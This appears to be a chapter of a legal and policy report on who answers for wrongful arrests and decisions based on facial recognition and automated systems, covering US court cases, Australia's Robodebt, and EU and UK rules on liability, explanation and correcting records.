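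Detective LaShauntia Oliver applied for a warrant the next day. A police captain and a prosecutor approved her request, and a magistrate signed it. Police had another lead. The man they had caught driving Walker's car had identified the woman as "Trinidad" and said they were friends on Facebook.

When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody on 16 February, she realised at once that police had the wrong person. Woodruff was eight months pregnant and had a large tattoo on her arm, and neither matched the suspect. Oliver told a superior, but said she did not have the authority to decide whether Woodruff stayed in custody because there was a valid warrant. She could not reach the prosecutor's office. She told the magistrate, who replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff went home that evening on a $100,000 personal bond, which required no payment in advance, and then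 to hospital with contractions.

The charges remained for another 19 days. At a hearing on 27 February, the prosecutor said he had no information about dismissing them, although Oliver had told one of the prosecutor's colleagues about the mistake ten days before. Oliver had also applied for Woodruff's phone records on 18 February without mentioning the pregnancy or the tattoo. Several people had been able to move the case towards an arrest, but everyone Oliver told about the mistake left it to someone else to stop the case.

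The city left the lawsuit by agreement in November 2024, and in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver on all the remaining claims. An officer who obtains a warrant is normally liable for the arrest only if she knowingly or recklessly misled the person who signed it, and accurate and complete information would have defeated the warrant. Levy considered only the final approved request, not earlier drafts, and Oliver had Walker's identification to support that request. Levy recognised that a face search can taint a line-up, but found that this did not make Oliver liable.

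Each approval of a warrant can also give a court another reason to excuse the officer who asked for it. In *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012), the Supreme Court treated the approval of a superior and a prosecutor as evidence that officers could reasonably have believed their warrant was valid. Judges and prosecutors have absolute immunity for most decisions to issue warrants and bring charges, so Woodruff could hardly have sued the officials whose signatures helped Oliver.

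The main thing left to challenge is therefore the honesty of the warrant application. In Florida, Robert Dillon's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that all three parts of the application against him were defective.

### The rules Detroit accepted and Indiana enacted

Another Detroit case ended with new rules for the police. In January 2020 officers arrested Robert Williams, who is Black, in front of his wife and daughters over the theft of watches from a shop. A face search had matched his old driving licence photograph with a security video. A security consultant who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft then chose him from a line-up. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

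Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and legal costs. It also agreed that officers may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search or a line-up that directly follows one. They must first have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The force must train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and audit cases since 2017 in which officers used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

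The line-up rule would have stopped the case against Woodruff if it had been in force in 2023. Her lawsuit failed, leaving her without compensation in court, a year after the city promised in a settlement to give up the practice that led to her arrest. The two outcomes are consistent because a settlement can require more than the Constitution does.

A settlement binds only the police force that signed it and eventually expires. Indiana's statute, which bars a line-up after a face search unless police have other evidence against the person, applies statewide until the legislature repeals it. But it may not help someone police have already arrested. Since *Virginia v. Moore*, a breach of state law has not been enough to win a section 1983 claim, so the person would need either a remedy under Indiana law or proof that police lacked probable cause.

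### Can an injured person sue the supplier?

None of these rulings imposed liability on a software company, and the supplier of the Peppermill's system has not been publicly identified. A company that only sells software will rarely count as acting for the state, so section 1983 claims against it will usually fail. The agency theory in *Mobley v. Workday* rests on discrimination statutes that apply to hiring.

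The European Union is about to make software suppliers easier to sue, but mainly for harms other than arrests, border refusals or lost jobs. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered a listed kind of harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

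| What happened to the person | Can it support a claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| An injury during a mistaken arrest | Yes, if a defect in the software caused it |
| A medically recognised psychological illness after detention | Yes, on the same condition |
| Lost liberty or humiliation, with no such illness | No |
| A lost job, or flights wasted after a refusal at the border | No, if the loss is only financial |
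| Discrimination by ranking software | No, not by itself |
| Destroyed private data | Yes, unless the data was used for professional purposes |

The directive therefore does not cover wrongful detention or refusal in itself. If detention makes someone ill, she can claim for the illness and for earnings she loses because of it. Two people held for three days after the same false match could have different rights, depending on whether a psychiatrist diagnoses an illness. It may also be hard to persuade a court that an occasional false match is a defect, since buyers know that no face recognition system is perfect.

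Where the directive applies, the manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the victim, which addresses part of Nissenbaum's complaint about licences that disclaim all damage. It also cannot pay less because a third party, such as a careless reviewer, contributed to the harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if it refuses. They may also presume a defect if the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant and she shows that a defect was likely.

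The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have applied to claims based on fault, including claims for discrimination and other violations of rights where national law counted these as harms. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty, courts would in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October.

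The loss matters less for police matches than it may seem, because the draft would have excluded most of the arrests described here. It stated that it was not meant for cases in which software only gave advice and a person assessed that advice before acting, since the harm could be traced to that person. This reasoning depended on courts being able to examine the reviewer's role easily, but the American cases show how readily reviewers can be excused.

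Data protection law may therefore be more useful to someone in Europe who loses a job or is detained. Article 82 of the GDPR allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the separate directive on police data contains a similar right. Where two organisations are responsible for the same unlawful processing, the GDPR lets the victim claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can recover a share from the other. But the claimant has to prove that somebody broke the data protection rules and that this harmed her, so she may have no claim if a lawful system makes a wrong prediction.

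### Robodebt and the named officials

Compensation alone does not reveal to the public who made the decisions. Australia tried to find out after Robodebt, its 2015–2019 scheme for recovering welfare payments. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half appeared to earn A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had correctly claimed benefits while out of work, the software could calculate that they owed money.

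Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not permit this use of averages, but the scheme went ahead. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and found that the government had wrongly demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

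A Royal Commission, an inquiry with power to compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel". Her report named individuals, unlike that of the commission on the September 2001 attacks, which Thompson criticised. She found that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme was proposed and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected the finding. She also found that Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department that operated the scheme, did nothing of substance when she received information that exposed its illegality.

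The software followed fixed rules and did only what its designers intended, so the case was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Imposing consequences was difficult. Holmes referred some people to other bodies in a sealed chapter. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell and another former head of the department, Renée Leon, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. The commission could penalise only those still employed, and the code does not cover ministers.

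The National Anti-Corruption Commission received six of the referrals and decided in June 2024 not to investigate. About 900 complaints followed. The commission's inspector, Gail Furness, found that its head, Paul Brereton, had not sufficiently removed himself from the decision despite a professional connection with one of the six people. She classed this as misconduct, meaning a mistake rather than deliberate wrongdoing. After an independent reviewer reconsidered the matter, the commission announced in February 2025 that it would investigate all six.

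The victims used the inquiry's evidence to reopen their case and allege that officials had knowingly acted unlawfully, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Taxpayers, including people who had received false debts, fund that sum.

### Who paid and who faced consequences

A civil court can award damages but cannot demote or dismiss an officer, which is usually up to the officer's employer. Officers also rarely pay the damages themselves. *Police Indemnification* (2014), by the law professor Joanna Schwartz, examined civil rights claims against police in dozens of American forces and found that officers had personally paid about 0.02% of the money paid out, with employers or insurers covering almost all the rest.

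| Case | Who has paid | What happened to the individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Killinger | The casino, an undisclosed sum; the claim against Reno is undecided | The officer is immune on the arrest claim but faces others, and has received training |
| Osorio | Nobody yet | The detective has to defend the lawsuit |
| Woodruff | No court award | The detective won; the officials who approved the warrant were not held liable |
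| Robert Williams | Detroit, $300,000 and legal costs | The settlement changed the force's rules but punished no officer |
| Green | San Francisco, $495,000 | The case settled before a jury could judge the sergeant |
| Kimberlee Williams | No known payment | Her lawyers say the time limit for a malicious prosecution claim has passed |
| Robodebt | The Australian government, in refunds and compensation | Twelve officials breached the code of conduct; ministers were outside it |

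Schwartz's finding weakens one argument for qualified immunity, which is that a single mistake could otherwise ruin an officer financially. If the employer pays, immunity mostly determines whether the victim receives anything. The employer's payment may also do little to change how officers behave. In many American cities the money comes from the general budget, so a lawsuit may not reduce the funding of the police department that skipped the check.

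## Can the person affected find out, object and have the record corrected?

A person can't sue over a face search that nobody has told them about. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become public, and her lawyers say the time limit for one of her claims had already passed. To correct a mistake, the person has to learn that software was involved, get an explanation, persuade somebody to change the result and have its effects undone. If half the people who reached each step completed it, about six in 100 would complete all four.

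### Why defendants often do not hear about a face search

Police normally treat a facial recognition match as a lead. They put the matched person's photograph in a line-up, and if a witness picks it, the prosecution relies on the witness. Prosecutors don't need to mention the software in court, and may sincerely think it has nothing to do with the case.

Police may also describe the search vaguely, as the Kentucky detective did when he wrote of "investigative tools". Some suppliers make their customers sign non-disclosure agreements. If a different police force ran the search, the local prosecutor may hold few records of it.

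### What the court ordered in *State v. Arteaga*

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a pistol and escaped with $8,950. A state analyst ran a facial recognition search, found no match, and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the security footage to the New York Police Department, where an officer identified Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". The employee chose him from a line-up, and so did her manager, who had not been there during the robbery. Arteaga said he had been visiting relatives in New York State.

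Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items about the search, including the software's name, its error rates and source code, the pictures the officer had submitted, and the full list of candidates. Prosecutors handed over the search results, which covered two of the thirteen. The trial judge refused the rest, reasoning that New Jersey's prosecutors did not control the New York police, and that the software had only supplied a photograph for the line-up, while the witnesses had identified Arteaga.

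The New Jersey Appellate Division overturned her decision in June 2023 (*State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga*, 2023). The judges reasoned that a line-up built around a mistaken match does not contain the culprit, so the witness cannot pick the right person. The search therefore affected how much weight the identifications deserved. The judges also held that the New York police had become part of the prosecution team, so prosecutors had to obtain the other eleven items themselves. Prosecutors objected that the material might not help Arteaga, but the judges replied that nobody could know this before seeing it. They found the line-ups flawed but not unreliable enough to exclude the witnesses' identifications.

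The ruling did little for Arteaga. According to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops' use of facial recognition technology* (2024), prosecutors then said they could not provide the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state. He had been in jail for nearly four years, and a friend of his aunt's who could have confirmed his alibi had died of COVID-19. He pleaded guilty so that he could go home to his children, which leaves open whether the match was right. His case shows how delay can defeat a right to information when the defendant is in jail and prosecutors lose little by waiting.

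Tamar Lerer, who argued his appeal for the state's public defender, told the New Jersey Monitor that other defence lawyers were not getting the material either. Prosecutors were telling them to subpoena it themselves, the same answer the appeal court had rejected.

### The narrower rule in *State v. Miles*

New Jersey's Supreme Court reconsidered the thirteen items in June 2026, in a murder case. An informant who had not seen the shooting recognised a man in nearby security footage as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name. An officer ran the profile picture through a face search and reported "a positive match" for Tybear Miles. But Fasciale (2026), writing for a unanimous court in *State v. Tybear Miles*, pointed out that one search had ranked Miles only eighth of ten candidates. A second search produced five high-ranking pictures, which the opinion describes in one place as showing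 Miles and in another as showing other people.

The State of New Jersey argued in its brief that the search was irrelevant because the informant's tip would have led police to Miles's sister and former girlfriend anyway. That may be true, but Miles disputed it, and his lawyer could hardly test the claim without knowing what the search had contributed. The court ordered prosecutors to disclose which tools the police had used and how, but it rejected the lower courts' view that every defendant should automatically receive all thirteen items.

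| What Arteaga's lawyers asked for | What Miles can obtain |
|---|---|
| Name, maker and version of the software | Yes |
| The analyst's report and qualifications | Yes |
| Error rates and test results | Yes, at least the published ones |
| Original and edited versions of the suspect's picture | Yes |
| Matched photograph and list of candidates, with scores | Yes; prosecutors had already supplied part of this |
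| Information about the photo database | Yes |
| Source code and other trade secrets | Only if he shows a "particularized need" |

For the last row, the prosecution must first show a good reason for confidentiality. Miles must then show why he needs the information. The judge will consider whether an expert supports the request, how specific it is, and whether a court order could protect the company's secrets.

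The distinction seems sensible in this case. Miles's lawyer told the judges he did not know how helpful the source code would be, whereas anyone can understand what ranking eighth on a list means. The test may be harder to meet for a defendant who suspects a fault in the software, because he may have to see the code to explain why he needs it. Arteaga had an expert to make the argument for him, but many defendants cannot afford one.

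Disclosure also depends on whether anyone kept the records. The New Jersey State Police said they had no record of a request in Miles's case, and the public defender's office found it "very unclear" where the search results had come from. The Supreme Court let the trial judge decide what should happen if prosecutors cannot comply.

A Washington State statute requires agencies that used face recognition on a defendant to tell the defendant before trial, whether or not the defendant suspects it.

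### What counts as an explanation

People who know that software was involved still need to understand what it did. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what a company must tell them, in Case C-203/22. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer a contract worth €10 a month. The refusal was puzzling because her credit score was good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the meaningful information that the GDPR requires. When she tried to enforce that decision, another court was unsure what the company had to provide and asked the Court of Justice.

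According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her only the algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it.

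Suppose a job applicant scores 58 when the pass mark is 60. The employer explains that its software counted four years of experience, and that six years would have given him 63. He has worked for seven years, so he can see at once that the software misread his CV. If the employer had instead given him a formula with 200 variables, he would have had the same information but would probably never have found the error.

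That kind of explanation is less useful for a face match, because a suspect can do little with the fact that a different face would have scored lower. He needs to know which picture the police submitted, how many candidates the software returned, and where he ranked among them. The New Jersey Supreme Court ordered prosecutors to disclose much the same information to Miles. Both courts concluded, by different reasoning, that someone affected by an output usually needs to know how an organisation used the software more than he needs the code.

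The Dun & Bradstreet case also limits what companies can withhold as trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information on this ground must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides whether the customer can see it. The authority or court may still refuse access, but national law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets.

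### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in the Austrian case applies to solely automated decisions, so an employer can try to avoid it by arguing that a recruiter was meaningfully involved. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act closes much of this gap because it applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person made the decision. People who are seriously affected by the decision and believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights are entitled to have the deployer clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected applicant can therefore go to the employer rather than the software company.

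Article 86 was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Act's main high-risk rules for recruitment, policing and similar uses now start on 2 December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, anyone who relies on the article before the later date can expect an argument about whether it has any effect yet.

The Act separately requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, which they need to know before they can ask for an explanation. For police, that duty follows the weaker notice rules in the EU's directive on police data. EU or national law can also restrict the right to an explanation under Article 86. A suspect may therefore get less of an explanation than a job applicant, even though an arrest usually does more harm than a rejection.

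### Objecting to the result in Britain

Since February 2026, British organisations that make a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement have had to give that person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Police have these duties under section 50C of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, and employers have similar duties under the UK GDPR.

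The safeguards are useful to someone who has information the software lacks. In the earlier example, the applicant could point out his three missing years, and the employer would have to have a person review the case. But he would have no such right if a recruiter had already been meaningfully involved. Suppose the recruiter says she read his application, but he suspects she approved the score in two seconds. He needs her records to prove it, and an employer that believes its review was adequate won't think it owes him an explanation. He can complain to the ICO, which can demand information from the employer.

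Police can skip all four safeguards when this is necessary to protect an official inquiry, the prevention or investigation of crime, public security, national security or other people's rights. The crime exemption could cover almost any face search before an arrest. When police use an exemption, they must have a person reconsider the decision, but a suspect who doesn't know about the decision can't tell that person, for example, that he was at work in another city. The Act does not make clear whether police must tell him once the reason for secrecy has passed.

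He can also ask the police force for the data it holds about him. The force may refuse on similar grounds, but he can then ask the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) to check whether the refusal was lawful. The ICO can examine material that he cannot see.

### Who has to show that the output was wrong

A suspect jailed because of an automated match may have to disprove it to get out, even though the prosecution has to prove guilt at trial. Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent 33 days in a local jail and another 50 in Jacksonville, Florida, over a stolen car. Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him his freedom, home, job* reports that Jacksonville police compared his photograph with security footage, and that the man who bought the car then picked him from a line-up. Richardson's wife says officers told her he was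 an "85% match".

Richardson had been at work nearly 400 miles away. He went free after his lawyer supplied his timesheets, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*. A detective could have asked the employer for the same timesheets before applying for a warrant. Richardson was also fortunate that his job recorded his hours. If he had spent the day alone at home, he would have had no timesheets to support his innocence.

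Outside the criminal courts, the burden of proof varies. The Amsterdam judges made Uber show what its reviewers had done, while Canadian visa applicants had to show that software had influenced the officer. The British safeguards let people contest a decision but do not specify who has to prove what. If an employer can answer every challenge by citing the original score, the applicant has to prove the score wrong without ever having seen the software that produced it.

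### What remains after the case ends

An arrest record can remain available even after the person has been cleared. Jacksonville sheriff's officers wrongfully arrested a father whom Payne calls "Nick". The arrest cost him $45,000, and a court order separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case, or remove it from their records, but a police report covered by the order stayed available, reportedly for more than a year.

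An impersonator had apparently used real pictures of Nick. If so, the software may have matched the pictures to him correctly and still led police to the wrong man, and information about its error rates would have been little help to him. He needed someone to ask who had been using the pictures, and later someone to make sure every office had carried out the judge's order.

Other copies may survive after official records disappear. Scanlan (2026) reports that by June 2026 the county's jail files had no record of Robert Dillon's arrest, and the court clerk's website had no record of his prosecution. But Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition in Policing* quotes his complaint, which alleges that his police photograph is still online and that people in his community still approach him about the case. An employer searching his name could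 therefore find a photograph linking him to an attempt to lure a child, but no court file showing that prosecutors dropped the charge.

Dropping the charges also does not restore what people lose while they wait. Dillon says he borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get bail, then could not work for a time and fell behind on his rent. By the time prosecutors dropped the case against Richardson, he had lost his job and his family had lost their car and home.

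### How a copied record can start a second chain

Police usually photograph people they arrest, and may add the photograph to the database they use for later searches. Arteaga's photograph was in New York's system because of two old convictions for offences other than robbery. If a wrongly arrested person's photograph stays in such a system, later searches may return that person as a candidate for unrelated crimes.

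The risk to people whose photographs are in a police database depends on how often police search it for someone who is not there. Every candidate such a search returns is wrong, a point made in Dillon's complaint, which is quoted in WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026). Suppose a database holds a million photographs and police run 100,000 such searches a year, each returning ten candidates. The searches produce a million wrong candidates, so the average photograph appears on one list a year. Most of these appearances lead to nothing, but someone whose photograph is not in the database cannot appear at all.

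An arrest caused by one false match can also make another false match more convincing. Detectives took Kimberlee Williams's record for bad cheques as support for a face match in a cheque fraud case. If police had left her Maryland charges on file without recording why prosecutors dropped them, the next detective might have seen what looked like a habit of bank fraud.

Deleting the police photograph does not always remove the person from searches. The Florida system that returned Dillon has also held driving licence photographs, so he might remain searchable even if every agency deleted the picture from his arrest. At its peak in 2021, more than 260 agencies could use the system.

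Copies also reach immigration officials and employers. In 2025, ICE compared foreign students' names with an FBI database and terminated some students' immigration records over charges that prosecutors had dropped. A background check company may copy a court file before a judge expunges it, then sell the old version to employers.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If an agency shares a wrong record with four organisations, and each shares it with three more, 17 organisations hold it. If the agency then corrects its own record, and each organisation that makes the correction has an 80% chance of getting each recipient to do the same, about five records will still be wrong on average. The person may not know which organisations still have the wrong record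 until one of them turns him down.

It is also not always obvious what a corrected record should contain. If software gave two faces a similarity score of 93%, a file that records the score is accurate even if the faces belong to different people. Deleting the entry would protect the innocent person from a detective who misreads it, but it would also remove evidence that person might need for a lawsuit and prevent auditors from counting the error. A better correction would remove the person's photograph from the searchable database and keep a record that the match was false in a sealed file that only courts and auditors could open.

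### How much secrecy an investigation needs

Police have good reasons to keep a face search secret at first, because a suspect who hears about it may flee, destroy evidence or threaten a witness. These reasons become much weaker once he is under arrest and knows he is a suspect. In the United States, federal law generally requires the authorities to notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the wiretap ends, though a judge can postpone this. Face searches could follow a similar rule, since they are no more secret than a wiretap.

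The dispute over Miles was narrower than it first appeared, because New Jersey's attorney general accepted that prosecutors should disclose basic information about how police had used the search. NJSACOP (2025), the state's association of police chiefs, focused on source code and other proprietary information about a tool that prosecutors did not plan to rely on at trial. A company has a real interest in protecting source code, which competitors could misuse, but it is much harder to see how a competitor or a criminal would benefit from learning that Miles came eighth on a list.

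Disclosing the list affects the privacy of the other candidates, most or all of whom had nothing to do with the crime. A court can protect them by letting the defence lawyer see their names but forbidding her to publish them. Withholding the list entirely would also protect their privacy, but one of them might be the culprit, and the defence would not know to investigate that person.

Secrecy also keeps police chiefs from learning about their own mistakes. If only one in five people wrongly charged after a face match finds out about the search, complaints about the software can reveal at most a fifth of those errors. A chief who sees few complaints may conclude that the officers' checks are working and leave the threshold and the training unchanged.
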